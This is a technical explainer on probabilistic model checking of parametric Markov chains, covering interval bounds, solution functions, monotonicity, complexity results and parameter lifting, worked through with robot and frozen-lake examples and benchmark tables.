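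*Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (Bart, Delahaye and colleagues, 2017) extends the result to a more permissive interpretation, in which a state may unfold into several copies with different probabilities. So an interval certificate for the robot would remain valid if the slip probability varied within its interval during a run.

The two readings can give different results when there is a time limit. For example, a robot at a junction drifts left with an unknown probability between 0 and 1 and otherwise drifts right. On the left, it falls with probability 0.4 and otherwise returns to the junction. On the right, it falls with probability 0.5 and otherwise reaches safe ground. With no time limit, the worst case under both readings is that the robot drifts left every time and eventually falls with probability 1.

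If we now count only falls within four moves, the robot has time to visit the junction twice. If the drift can change, the worst case is a left drift on the first visit and a right drift on the second, and the robot falls with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. With a fixed drift, the probability is at most 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. A tool that handles the time limit by adding a step counter to the state will return 0.7, because it treats the junction at the first and third moves as two separate states. For a fixed drift, 0.7 is a sound upper bound but higher than necessary.

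LTL requirements cause the same difficulty. Suppose the robot crosses one slippery square twice, and the requirement forbids a slip on the first crossing followed by a full step on the second. For a fixed p in [0.3, 0.6], the forbidden sequence has probability p(1−p), which is at most 0.25. If p may change between crossings, the probability can be as high as 0.42. This difficulty arises even though the original chain has only one slippery state, because its product with the automaton has two, one for each crossing.

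Benedikt and colleagues point out that, for this reason, if the probabilities are fixed, the product no longer reduces the problem to interval reachability. Their method searches for the worst fixed probabilities by expectation maximisation, which improves an initial guess step by step. The search may end at a local optimum, so it can find a violation but cannot rule one out.

*Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (Dutreix and Coogan, 2018) uses the second reading, in which the probabilities can change, and bounds the probability of satisfying any ω-regular property, including any LTL formula. Fixed probabilities are a special case of changing ones, so these bounds are also sound under the first reading, though they may be loose.

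In PCTL, the readings can disagree even if the robot never visits a state twice. According to Sen and colleagues, two probability bounds in one formula are enough, and neither has to be nested in the other. For example, every fixed slip probability satisfies the requirement that the robot on the path slips either with probability at most 0.4 or with probability at least 0.4. Under the second reading, each half of the requirement must hold for all permitted choices. The first half fails because the slip probability can be 0.6, and the second because it can be 0.3, so the whole requirement fails.

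Chen and colleagues show that treating each half separately, as the second reading does, allows PCTL to be checked in polynomial time. If the probabilities are fixed, a single chain has to account for all parts of the formula at once, and the problem becomes at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of integers exceeds a given integer. When they published this in 2013, whether the square-root problem belongs to NP had been an open question since 1976. In a parametric chain, a similar difficulty already arises for the probability of ever reaching a failure state, because p must have the same value in every state where it occurs.

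## Can the dependencies be kept exactly?

The interval calculation loses the connection between states because it replaces p with numbers in each state separately. If p stays a symbol, the result is a formula in which every p has the same value. This formula, called the solution function, gives the probability of reaching the target for every choice of the parameters. The robot formula, p(1−p)q, and the frozen lake formula are both solution functions.

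### Removing states one at a time

Suppose that a slip on the ledge no longer leaves the robot safe but sends it back to the path, where it has to cross again. Let x₀ be the probability of falling from the path and x₁ the probability of falling from the ledge:

x₀ = p · x₁  
x₁ = p · x₀ + (1−p) · q

State elimination solves such equations by removing states until a single move leads from the start to each outcome. Every time it removes a state, it adds shortcuts around it, and the probability of a shortcut is the product of the two moves it replaces. For this robot, the steps are:

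1. Remove the edge. The ledge now leads directly to a fall with probability (1−p)q and to safe ground with probability (1−p)(1−q).
2. Remove the ledge. The path now leads to a fall with probability p(1−p)q and back to itself with probability p². Otherwise it leads to safe ground.
3. Remove the loop from the path to itself by dividing the other probabilities by 1−p².

The division accounts for repeated attempts. The robot may go round the loop any number of times before it leaves, and 1 + p² + p⁴ + … equals 1/(1−p²). The probability of falling is therefore p(1−p)q/(1−p²), which simplifies to

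pq / (1+p).

At p = 0.4 and q = 0.7 this is 0.2, compared with 0.168 for the original robot.

The formula is wrong at p = 1. It gives q/2, but a robot that always slips moves between the path and the ledge forever and never falls. In a chain with loops, the true probability can jump at a parameter value where a transition disappears. *Parameter synthesis for Markov models* (Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2024) defines solution functions only for values that keep every transition possible.

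Substituting one equation into the other gives the same formula. State elimination is essentially Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, with fractions of polynomials in place of numbers.

An engineer can also use the formula to find exactly where a requirement stops holding. If q is 0.7 and the limit is 25%, the returning robot meets the limit only for p up to 5/9, or about 0.556.

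### When one corner settles the whole region

The fraction pq/(1+p) rises with q and with p, because p/(1+p) equals 1 − 1/(1+p). The worst surface in the region is therefore at the corner p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, where the robot falls with probability 0.2625. The interval calculation uses a slip probability of 0.6 on the path and 0.3 on the ledge, which gives about 0.359. A 30% limit therefore holds for the whole region, but the interval bound cannot prove it. Checking one ordinary Markov chain at that corner can, provided we know that the function rises in both parameters.

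A function is monotonic in a parameter if it never decreases, or never increases, as the parameter increases. Whether a function is monotonic depends on the region of parameter values. On the frozen lake, the probability of falling in increases for p between 0.6 and 0.7 but decreases above about 0.77. For the original robot, computing the probability of falling at three values of p is enough to rule out monotonicity, because it is higher at p = 0.5 than at 0.3 or 0.6.

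Proving monotonicity is harder. An exact method computes the solution function, differentiates it and asks a solver whether the derivative ever has the wrong sign. Spel, Junges and Katoen (2019), in *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?*, found this too slow even for medium-sized problems and developed a cheaper test that looks at one state at a time. Let P′(s,t) be the derivative with respect to p of the probability of moving from s to t. The chain is locally increasing in p at state s if

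Σₜ P′(s,t) · xₜ ≥ 0 at every instantiation in the region.

This condition describes what happens if the surface becomes slightly more slippery only at state s. If every state is locally increasing, the solution function is increasing, so it is globally monotonic.

The converse is false, as the returning robot shows. On the path, the sum is x₁, which is positive because a slip there leads to the ledge instead of to safety. On the ledge, the sum is x₀ − q, which is negative because a slip there takes the robot away from the edge. So the chain is locally increasing at one state and locally decreasing at the other, but globally increasing because the extra danger on the path outweighs the extra safety on the ledge.

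The algorithm of Spel and colleagues needs only the order of x₀ and x₁, not their exact values. A state's probability of failure always lies between the lowest and the highest of its successors' probabilities. For the returning robot, this puts the states in the order safe ground, path, ledge, edge, fallen. A state with two successors is then locally increasing if a higher p makes the more dangerous one more likely. When the algorithm cannot order two states, it assumes an order and tries to justify it later. It returns "increasing", "decreasing" or "unknown".

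For the returning robot and the parameter p, the quick test returns "unknown", so it fails in a case where the interval bound is loose. In chains like the robot's, with at most two successors and one parameter per state, the test succeeds for every parameter only if the interval bound is already exact.

The test is more useful when only some parameters pass it. The returning robot's chain is locally increasing in q, a parameter that matters only at the edge. An engineer can therefore set q to 0.7 and check a line of values for p instead of a rectangle. In Spel and colleagues' experiments, using monotonicity made an existing method for dividing the parameter space into safe and unsafe parts up to ten times faster. Their later paper, *Finding Provably Optimal Markov Chains* (2021), combines the test with parameter lifting.

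Any method that efficiently decides global monotonicity in every case could also be used to verify regions efficiently. To check whether the returning robot's failure probability stays at or below 30%, we can add a new starting state. With probability r it leads to a state that fails with probability exactly 0.3, and otherwise it leads to the start of the path, where the failure probability is x₀. The overall failure probability is then x₀ + r(0.3 − x₀). This never decreases with r on any surface exactly when x₀ never exceeds 0.3, so a monotonicity test that is always correct would also verify the region.

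### Letting a solver search for a counterexample

Even if no corner is obviously the worst, a solver can search the whole region. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that no such values exist. To certify the 30% limit, we ask for a violation:

- x₀ = p · x₁ and x₁ = p · x₀ + (1−p) · q
- 0.3 ≤ p ≤ 0.6 and 0.6 ≤ q ≤ 0.7
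- x₀ > 0.3

If the solver proves that these constraints have no solution, the policy meets the limit throughout the region. If it finds a solution, the values of p and q are a genuine counterexample, because both equations use the same p. With a limit of 25%, for example, it could return p = 0.58 and q = 0.7.

The constraints are nonlinear because they multiply unknowns such as p and x₁. This encoding needs one variable per state and one per parameter. Junges and colleagues observe that models with thousands of states often have too many variables for the solvers.

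The alternative is to compute the solution function beforehand, which eliminates the state variables, and give the solver only pq/(1+p) > 0.3 and the bounds on p and q. Here the proof can be done by hand. Since q is at most 0.7, a violation would require 0.7p > 0.3 + 0.3p, so p would have to exceed 0.75, which is outside the region. In larger models, this encoding replaces many simple equations with a single constraint that can be very large.

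### The price of exactness

Jansen and colleagues give a small chain that shows how large a solution function can become. It has n parameters and n+2 states, and the probability of reaching its target is (1−x₁)(1−x₂)…(1−xₙ). The expanded product has 2ⁿ terms, more than a billion for 30 parameters.

The order in which state elimination removes states also matters, and finding the best order is itself a hard problem. Intermediate fractions can grow much larger than the final result. The factor 1−p cancelled easily for the robot, but finding common factors of polynomials in many variables takes a lot of computation. Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (2017), in *Parametric Markov Chains*, showed that tools can do better with fraction-free Gaussian elimination, which keeps every intermediate entry a polynomial.

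The time needed to compute the solution function grows exponentially with the number of parameters but only polynomially with the number of states. Baier and colleagues (2020) used this to show that region verification takes polynomial time for any fixed number of parameters. Once the solution function has replaced the state variables, only the parameters remain unknown, and *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) explains that polynomial constraints can be decided in polynomial time when the number of variables is fixed.

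Shared parameters help here. A robot with the same slip probability in a thousand states has only one parameter, so adding more states of the same kind keeps the problem in the polynomial case. The computation can still be slow, because the exponents can be large.

With no limit on the number of parameters, the problem becomes much harder. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen, Pérez and Winkler, 2020) relates it to the existential theory of the reals (ETR). Problems in this class involve deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. The class includes every problem in NP, and all of its problems can be solved with polynomial memory, though possibly not in polynomial time.

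Deciding whether some instantiation reaches a threshold is complete for the existential theory of the reals (ETR). Region verification, which requires proving that no violating instantiation exists, is co-ETR-complete, whereas interval verification takes only polynomial time.

The hardness result works by disguising algebra as a Markov chain. Jansen and colleagues start with the question of whether −2x²y + y can be at least 5. A probability cannot be negative, so they rewrite the expression as

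2(1−x)xy + 2(1−x)y + 2(1−y) + y − 2.

Moving the −2 to the other side and dividing by 8 leaves four terms, with coefficients 2/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8, that must sum to at least 7/8. A chain can enter one of four branches with these probabilities and otherwise end in a sink. Each branch continues with one move for each factor x, 1−x, y or 1−y in its term, taken with that probability. The chain can reach its target with probability at least 7/8 exactly when the original inequality has a solution with x and y between 0 and 1.

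This chain has no loops, and its only parametric probabilities are a parameter or 1 minus a parameter. Simple transitions therefore do not rule out the worst case. Neither does a threshold of 1/2, since *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists the problem for loop-free chains with that threshold as ETR-complete.

### How far the exact methods get

Worst-case results say little about ordinary models, so Junges and colleagues measured how the methods perform on published benchmarks. They computed solution functions in 18 ways, combining different elimination methods and orders with and without merging equivalent states beforehand. Each run had one hour and 16 GB of memory. These are the fastest times for four of the models:

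| Model | States / transitions | Parameters | Terms in numerator / denominator | Fastest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ring with nine processes | 513 / 20,196 | 1 | 151 / 152 | 114 s |
| Circuit of unreliable gates | 681,362 / 1,065,797 | 2 | 4,653 / 1 | 111 s |
| Larger circuit of unreliable gates | 1,697,732 / 2,653,937 | 2 | 10,260 / 1 | 3,031 s |
| Wireless network scheduler | 392 / 1,023 | 52 | 1,377 / 1 | 0.12 s |

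The token ring took about as long as a circuit with more than a thousand times as many states. Its states average about 39 outgoing transitions, compared with fewer than two for the circuit's. Removing a state connects each of its predecessors directly to each of its successors, so the amount of computation grows quickly in highly connected chains. The sepsis policy's induced chain has about 49 transitions per state, which suggests that computing its solution function could be slow even with a single parameter.

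Computing the scheduler's function took a fraction of a second despite its 52 parameters, so the worst-case exponential growth need not occur in practice. But success can depend on the elimination order. For a token ring with seven processes, seven of the 18 configurations did not finish, while most of the others finished within about a second.

A solver may be unable to bound a function even when it has the formula. For the seven-process ring, Junges and colleagues asked whether the expected time to recover from an error was at least 5 in each of six parameter intervals. Computing the solution function took less than a second in the fastest runs, but the result was a ratio of polynomials of degree 28 and 30. Using this function, the solver could not settle any of the intervals in two minutes. Using the original equations, it settled five of the six, in 12 to 53 seconds each.

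On a small circuit with 178 states and two parameters, the solver settled all five regions in less than 0.2 seconds each using the solution function, compared with 5 to 46 seconds using the equations. Parameter lifting took about 0.01 seconds per region in both models, but it left two of the ring's six intervals and three of the circuit's five regions undecided because it works with bounds.

The solvers mostly cannot handle larger models. On a circuit with about 155,000 states, the solver classified less than 1% of the parameter space in an hour with either encoding, while parameter lifting classified 99%. But on a small version of the network scheduler, with 52 states and eight parameters, the solver classified 32% using the solution function, and parameter lifting classified 12%. Exact methods are therefore most useful for small models and for regions that approximate methods cannot decide.

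### Making elimination faster

The exponential size of a solution function depends partly on how the function is written. The product (1−x₁)…(1−xₙ) has n factors, but multiplying it out gives 2ⁿ terms. In *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains*, Gainer, Hahn and Schewe therefore store functions as arithmetic circuits, which are networks of additions, multiplications and similar operations. A circuit stores a subexpression once even if several formulas use it. The tool no longer has to look for common factors, and it ran 20 to 120 times faster than when it stored functions as ordinary fractions.

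For one of their models, an anonymous communication protocol with about 990,000 states, elimination and evaluation at 361 combinations of parameter values took 29 seconds in total. The version with fractions did not finish within an hour, and checking an ordinary chain separately for each combination took about 17 minutes.

Engelen, Pérez and Rao (2025) prove in *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* that the function and its derivatives always have circuits of polynomial size, even if the written-out function is exponentially large. This does not make region verification easy, because a circuit makes it fast to evaluate the function at one point but does not give its maximum. They also merge some of the states that have the same probability of reaching the target at every instantiation. This sped up the monotonicity test in many cases and sometimes helped parameter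 lifting.

### Dividing the system into parts

Many large models consist of several interacting components, and the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of components. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata*, give rules for verifying parametric components separately. In their example, a sender transmits a message to a receiver over an unreliable broadcast channel. For every parameter value in the region, an engineer proves three statements:

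- The sender suffers a collision with probability below 0.1.
- If the probability of a collision is below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
- If the probability of a broadcast is at least 0.8, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7.

Together, they prove, without building the combined model, that the message arrives with probability at least 0.7. The paper develops the theory of these rules and shows how to derive the whole system's monotonicity from that of its components.

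The proof is sound, but it can lose a dependency between components at their interface. The bound of 0.1 on collisions has to hold for every parameter value, even if the value that causes the most collisions is also the one at which the channel works best. The original robot's interval bound of 0.294 is likewise too high because it multiplies separate worst cases for the path and the ledge.

### Checking a finite list of environments

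Exact verification is conceptually simpler if there are only finitely many possible environments. For a fixed policy, a model checker can check each environment in turn. The number of cases becomes a problem if there are very many environments or if the policy has not yet been chosen.

*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák et al., 2025) addresses the problem of finding one policy that performs well enough in every environment on a given list. In the paper's example, a beetle must reach a target on a small grid of coloured tiles. It must always move in the same direction on tiles of the same colour, and it may start in any of three places.

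Their tool, SMPMC, combines a solver with a model checker. The solver fixes some of the choices, such as the direction on red tiles. The model checker then calculates the best result still possible, letting the open choices differ between states even where they should be the same. If even this optimistic result is too low, the solver discards every way of completing the partial choice. Otherwise, it fixes more choices until none are open. The tool ignores dependencies only when ruling out partial choices, so it either finds a suitable policy that respects all of them or proves that none exists.

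A finite list works when there are only finitely many possibilities, such as three starting positions or two models of a wheel. A slip probability can take any value in an interval, so a finite list always leaves gaps. The worst case may lie in a gap, just as it lies between the corners of the original robot's box.

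## Does parameter lifting keep the dependencies?

Checking a finite list of slip probabilities can miss a worst case that lies between them. Parameter lifting also checks only finitely many values, the two ends of each parameter's interval, but it chooses an end separately at each state. The resulting bound holds for all the values in between. Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models: Faster Than Ever*.

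A single pass of parameter lifting keeps the dependencies within each state but discards those between states. Splitting the parameter region and repeating the pass on each piece can approximate the discarded dependencies as closely as needed, but the number of pieces can become enormous.

### Turning parameters into choices

The method works as follows:

1. Give each state its own copy of every parameter that occurs there. The robot's p becomes p₁ on the path and p₂ on the ledge, and each may lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6.
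2. Replace each copy by a choice between the two ends of its interval. On the path, one action slips with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.6. A state with k parameters gets 2ᵏ actions.
3. The result is an MDP without parameters. Compute the highest and the lowest probability of failure that any sequence of choices can produce.
4. If the highest probability is at or below the threshold, accept the region. If the lowest is above the threshold, reject it. Otherwise, split the region and start again on each piece.

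In this MDP, an imaginary opponent chooses how slippery each place is, while the robot's policy is already fixed. The worst opponent for the robot picks 0.6 on the path, 0.3 on the ledge and 0.7 at the edge, which gives 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294. The most lenient one gives 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.072. These are the same bounds as for the interval chain.

### Why the two ends are enough

Every instantiation of the original chain is also an instantiation of the chain with copies, with all copies of each parameter equal. The worst case with copies is therefore at least as bad as the true worst case.

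It remains to show that the worst case with copies lies at the ends of the intervals. Take one copy x, which occurs only in state s, and hold all the others fixed. After leaving s, the chain may fail without returning to s, with probability f(x), or return to s first, with probability g(x). The probability F of failing from s is then

F = f(x) + g(x) · F, so F = f(x) / (1 − g(x)).

The chain does not meet x again until it returns to s, so if the transition probabilities are linear in x, then f and g are too. A ratio of two linear functions is monotonic as long as its denominator is never zero, so F is highest at one end of x's interval. Moving x to that end does not lower the probability of failing from the initial state, because that probability never falls as F rises. Doing this for each copy, one at a time, gives a worst case in which every copy is at an end of its interval, and the MDP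 contains that case.

The argument does not work for the robot's original p, which occurs in two states, because the product p(1−p)q is largest in the middle of the interval.

### What a single pass keeps

The opponent chooses one value for all transitions leaving a state. Lifting therefore gives the exact value of 0.5 without helper states in the earlier example with three successors, where separate intervals gave 0.65. On the frozen lake, with p between 0.6 and 0.7, one pass gives 23.4%, the same as the earlier figure for a separate p on each square.

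If every state has at most two successors, as in the robot's chain, one pass of parameter lifting is no better than the interval calculation. The parametric chain still has an advantage because it records which transitions share a parameter. When an engineer restricts p to [0.3, 0.4], the restriction applies on both the path and the ledge, so the opponent can no longer combine 0.6 in one place with 0.3 in the other. An interval chain doesn't keep the parameter names, so there is no way to tell that the two intervals should be restricted together.

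### Certifying the robot piece by piece

The probability of falling always rises with q, so only p needs splitting. For a piece in which p lies between a and b, the bound is b × (1−a) × 0.7. These are the results for a threshold of 20%:

| Range of p | Bound | Within 20%? |
|---|---|---|
| [0.3, 0.6] | 0.294 | Not proved |
| [0.3, 0.4] | 0.196 | Proved |
| [0.4, 0.6] | 0.252 | Not proved |
| [0.4, 0.467] | 0.196 | Proved |
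| [0.467, 0.533] | 0.199 | Proved |
| [0.533, 0.6] | 0.196 | Proved |

The range [0.4, 0.6] needs at least three pieces, because a single cut would have to be at 0.476 or below for the left piece to pass and at 0.524 or above for the right piece to pass. Together with [0.3, 0.4], the three pieces cover the whole region, so they certify the 20% threshold that the interval chain could not.

The same procedure works for the reconstructed policy on the frozen lake. Halving each piece that fails gives four pieces: [0.6, 0.65], [0.65, 0.675], [0.675, 0.6875] and [0.6875, 0.7]. Their highest bound is 19.4%, so seven passes, including the failed ones, are enough to prove that the agent falls into the water with probability below 20% for every p between 0.6 and 0.7.

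### When splitting never ends

Near p = 0.5, the robot's bound on a piece of width w is too high by about 0.35w, so a threshold close to the true maximum requires narrow pieces. For a threshold of 17.6%, a piece centred on 0.5 has to be less than 0.003 wide.

If the threshold is 17.5%, exactly the true maximum, the procedure never finishes, even though the statement is true. Any piece that contains p = 0.5 and q = 0.7 has a bound above 17.5%, however narrow its range of p, so the procedure cannot accept it. It cannot reject the piece either, because every surface in it meets the threshold. This problem does not arise when all copies of a parameter take the same value in the worst case, as for the earlier robot that slides back to its starting point, because the first pass then gives the true maximum.

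Engineers often want to know which parts of a region are safe, not just whether all of it is. Junges and colleagues note that splitting can finish this task only if the safe and unsafe parts are each made up of finitely many boxes. For the robot and a threshold of 15%, the border between the two parts is the curve p(1−p)q = 0.15, so some boxes will contain both safe and unsafe surfaces however small the boxes are. Tools therefore stop once they have classified a chosen share of the region, typically 95%.

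Stopping here is reasonable when exploring a design, but it doesn't certify the whole region. The engineer has to prove the remaining 5% another way, for example with an exact solver, or exclude it from the claim.

### How the number of pieces grows

The number of slices needed for the interval of p depends on the required precision. For the earlier robot, which falls after five pairs of a slip and a full step, the true worst-case probability of a fall is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, and the bound from one pass is 13 times as high. Five equal slices are enough to prove a limit of one fall in 500 runs. Getting the bound within 10% of the true value takes 32 slices, because the bound multiplies five factors of p(1−p) and the excess in each has to be below 2%.

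Running 32 passes for one parameter is easily feasible, but a uniform grid over four such parameters has 32⁴ cells, or about a million, and each cell needs its own pass.

A tool can avoid much of this work by using large pieces wherever the bound is well below the threshold. Junges and colleagues also test a few points in each piece first, which only requires checking ordinary Markov chains. If one point is safe and another is unsafe, the tool splits the piece without running a pass. If all the points are safe, it tries to prove that the whole piece is safe. Halving the ranges of all n parameters creates 2ⁿ pieces, while halving only one range creates two larger pieces, on which the check is more likely to fail again.

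A tool can handle more parameters if it does not have to cover the whole region. *Finding an ε-Close Minimal Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Salmani and Katoen, 2023) applies parameter lifting to networks of conditional probabilities, such as those linking an infection to test results. It searches for a small change to the probabilities that makes a requirement hold. In one example, a patient takes the same antigen test twice, so the false-positive rates occur in several places.

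The search starts with a small box around the original values, enlarges it if it contains no solution, and stops once it finds a piece of the box in which the requirement holds. This is feasible for up to eight parameters in networks with 100 variables. A certificate is harder to obtain because the requirement must hold in every piece.

### What the method requires

The proof assumes the transition probabilities are linear in each copy. Quatmann and colleagues therefore allow expressions such as 1−p and pq, but not p². Junges and colleagues also allow fractions if all transitions leaving a state have the same denominator. These conditions ensure each transition probability is monotonic in each parameter.

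Ignoring the restriction can produce a false certificate. Suppose an engineer simplifies the robot's chain by merging the path and the ledge into one state, which leads to the edge with probability p(1−p). This probability is 0.21 at one end of the interval and 0.24 at the other. The method would then report a maximum of 0.24 × 0.7 = 0.168 and certify a threshold of 17%, although the robot falls with probability 0.175 at p = 0.5. This is the same mistake as checking only the corners of the box. For this reason, Quatmann and colleagues eliminate only states with constant probabilities when they simplify models. Heck and colleagues generalised the method in 2025 to handle polynomials such as p(1−p).

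The region has to be a closed box in which every instantiation gives valid probabilities. This can be awkward if a state has three successors with probabilities p, q and 1−p−q. If p and q both range from 0.3 to 0.6, the box contains the point p = q = 0.6, where the third probability is −0.2.

Finally, every transition must have a nonzero probability throughout the region. The proof divides by 1−g(x), which could be zero if a robot were certain to keep returning to the same state. In their experiments, Quatmann and colleagues let each parameter range from 0.00001 to 0.99999, which excludes only values very close to 0 and 1.

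### How far it scales

Quatmann and colleagues tested the method on published benchmarks, using one processor core and a limit of one hour. They split each parameter space until they had classified at least 95% of it as safe or unsafe. These are some of their results, with the faster of two configurations for each model:

| Model | Parameters | States | Pieces checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
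| Anonymous communication protocol | 2 | 45,421,597 | 119 | 2,935 s |
| Circuit of unreliable gates | 2 | 865,592 | 360 | 735 s |
| File transfer over unreliable channels | 2 | 20,744 | 195 | 8 s |
| The same file transfer | 4 | 20,744 | – | Over 1 hour |
| Smaller file transfer | 4 | 1,304 | 1,251,220 | 1,597 s |

An earlier method in PRISM took more than an hour on every model in the table. The circuit is better evidence that parameter lifting can handle large chains than the model with 45 million states. Merging equivalent states reduced that model to 120 states, but it helped little on the circuit, where the faster run didn't use it.

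The file transfer results confirm the estimate for four parameters. A model with 1,304 states and four parameters required more than a million pieces, while one with 20,744 states and two parameters required 195.

Lost dependencies were not the main reason for this splitting. In a separate experiment, Quatmann and colleagues divided each parameter space into 625 equal pieces without splitting them further. For the file transfer with four parameters, lifting classified 58.5% of the pieces. Another 40.6% had both safe and unsafe corners, so even an exact method would have had to split them. Only 0.8% were undecided without this explanation. The largest such share among the four Markov chains they report was 3.2%, for a circuit with 35,112 states. The unexplained pieces made up nearly a third of the circuit's undecided pieces, so the loosened bound may have mattered there. In the other three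 chains, they made up less than a tenth.

Experiments by Junges and colleagues, first published in 2019, show that lifting takes longer near the border between safe and unsafe parameter values. On a circuit with 1.7 million states and two parameters, lifting classified half of the parameter space in 54 seconds, 90% in 254 seconds and 98% in 1,861 seconds. On a circuit with about 155,000 states, the times were 3, 16 and 152 seconds.

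Lifting did much worse on a token ring with five processes, although the model has only 33 states and one parameter. It covered 64% of the parameter space within milliseconds but only another 2% in the rest of the hour. Exact solvers covered 99% within 15 seconds. The excess vanishes as pieces shrink, but not necessarily fast enough to make useful progress in the time available. An exact method may work better for a model with few states and one parameter.

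### Costs, deadlines and memory

Besides reachability probabilities, parameter lifting can bound expected costs, such as the average time a robot takes to finish. The costs may contain parameters. The robot must finish with probability 1 at every instantiation in the region, since otherwise the expected cost is infinite or undefined.

Parameter lifting also supports step limits and LTL requirements, through the step counter and the automaton product described earlier. Both constructions create several versions of the same state, and a lifting pass gives each version its own copy of p.

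For the earlier robot that crosses one slippery square twice, one pass therefore gives the interval bound of 0.42 instead of the true maximum of 0.25. Splitting the interval for p in half lowers the bound to 0.33, so splitting reduces this loss too. The interval methods in the literature leave the loss in place when they treat the versions as unrelated.

Parameter lifting requires more preparation when there are real-time deadlines. For example, a communication system might have to keep the probability that a queue fills up within three seconds below some limit, without knowing exactly how fast messages arrive. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (van de Glind, Volk and Willemse, 2026) extends lifting to such problems. In a Markov automaton, the system waits for a random time in some states, and in others an action is chosen immediately. The parameters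 can be the rates at which the system leaves its waiting states.

The method first divides time into short steps of length δ. In each step, the probability of leaving a state with exit rate λ is 1−e^(−λδ). Lifting cannot handle the exponential directly, so the method replaces it with polynomials that lie just above and below it, then applies lifting to the resulting parametric MDP.

This adds two errors to the one from lifting. The error from the polynomials is negligible in practice, but the error from dividing time into steps can leave a piece of the region undecided however small the piece is, because splitting the region does not reduce this error. The tool then has to use shorter time steps. In one example, reducing this error from 0.001 to 0.0001 raised the computation time for a single region from 12.5 to 124 seconds.

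Within 15 minutes, the new method classified 98.3% of the parameter space for a polling system with 990 states and two parameters. For continuous-time Markov chains, which have no choices of action, the specialised tool PRISM-PSY was much faster. It classified 99.9% of the space for a manufacturing model with 4,600 states in 67 seconds, while the new method had reached 73.4% when its time ran out. But the new method also covers automata with choices and models with unknown transition probabilities, which PRISM-PSY does not support.

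### Using it in Storm

The model checker Storm includes parameter lifting in its tool for parametric models. The tool can verify a whole region of parameter values, divide it into safe and unsafe parts, or search it for values that meet a requirement. It can also compute the solution function, and it has experimental modes for sampling and for testing monotonicity. It normally assumes that no parameter value removes a transition.

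Rounding errors matter for a certificate because the MDP is usually solved by value iteration. Junges and colleagues therefore use fast approximate arithmetic first, then confirm the result with exact fractions before they classify a region. The confirmation uses policy iteration, which improves the opponent's choices step by step.

The example in Storm's documentation is a file transfer model with 135 states and two channels, each with a reliability between 0.1 and 0.9. The requirement is that the transfer fails with probability at most 99%. Storm proves this for 95.3% of the parameter region within a hundredth of a second and leaves 4.7% undecided. According to the solution function, which Storm also computes for this model, the requirement is violated in only about 0.7% of the region, so most of the undecided part is safe. By default, Storm stops once it has decided 95% of the region,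 but the user can raise this threshold to 99%.

Storm can also search for the minimum or maximum of a probability to within a chosen tolerance, which avoids the problem of a threshold that equals the true optimum. In the file transfer, it finds a failure probability of 0.000573, guaranteed to be within 0.0001 of the minimum. The true minimum is about 0.000495, which occurs when both channels have a reliability of 0.9. For the robot, lifting could never prove the threshold of 0.175 itself, but a search for the maximum would place the worst case within 0.001 of 0.175 after finitely many splits, if that were the chosen tolerance.

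## Can the model be rewritten so that the bounds lose less?

Splitting a region compensates for lost dependencies through many small calculations. Another approach is to rewrite the chain beforehand so that fewer states share a parameter. For the robot, the slip on the path and the full step on the ledge can be combined into a single move to the edge with probability p(1−p). Standard parameter lifting cannot safely handle this expression, so Heck and colleagues developed the big-step transformation, which creates such expressions, and generalized parameter lifting, which can handle them safely.

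### Ranges instead of choices

Generalized lifting builds an interval chain instead of the MDP that standard lifting builds. It replaces each transition's expression with the range of values the expression takes in the region. For example, when p is between 0.3 and 0.6, p(1−p) is lowest at p = 0.3 and highest at p = 0.5, so its interval is [0.21, 0.25]. Generalized lifting then computes the worst case with the interval Bellman equation and, if the bound is too loose, splits the region as before.

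This works for any polynomial. If the polynomial is short, the tool uses a solver to find where its derivative is zero. For long polynomials, it computes an interval that certainly contains the range but may be wider. One way is to start from the value at the midpoint and limit how far the polynomial can move away from it. At the midpoint p = 0.45, the value of p(1−p) is 0.2475. Its derivative, 1−2p, is at most 0.4 in absolute value, and no point in the interval is more than 0.15 from the midpoint, so the expression stays within 0.06 of 0.2475. The resulting interval, [0.1875, 0.3075], is too wide but sound, and the excess shrinks quickly when the tool splits the region.

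Intervals also help when a single state has many parameters, because each parameter doubles the number of actions in standard lifting. Heck and colleagues tested standard and generalized lifting on a state with a separate parameter for all but one of its successors. With 23 successors (22 parameters), standard lifting needed about four million actions and took 126 seconds. With 24 successors, it ran out of memory. Generalized lifting took about 0.04 seconds even with 32 successors.

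The drawback is the loss within a single state, which standard lifting avoids. In the earlier example with probabilities p/2, p/2 and 1−p, the bound rises from 0.5 back to 0.65.

On benchmarks that both methods support, generalized lifting took 1.46 times as long on average and needed almost the same number of pieces. However, Heck and colleagues describe these benchmarks as simple chains, in which every probability is either a constant or, for a parameter p, p or 1−p. A state with parameters then has exactly two successors and cannot have this loss. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how much the loss matters in a chain like the frozen lake, where the agent can slip to either side.

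### Regions with invalid points and vanishing transitions

Generalized lifting also accepts boxes that contain invalid points, as in the earlier example of a state with probabilities p, q and 1−p−q, where both parameters range from 0.3 to 0.6. It ignores the invalid points, because the probabilities in an interval chain must sum to 1. The third transition gets the interval [0, 0.4], and the certificate covers every valid point in the box.

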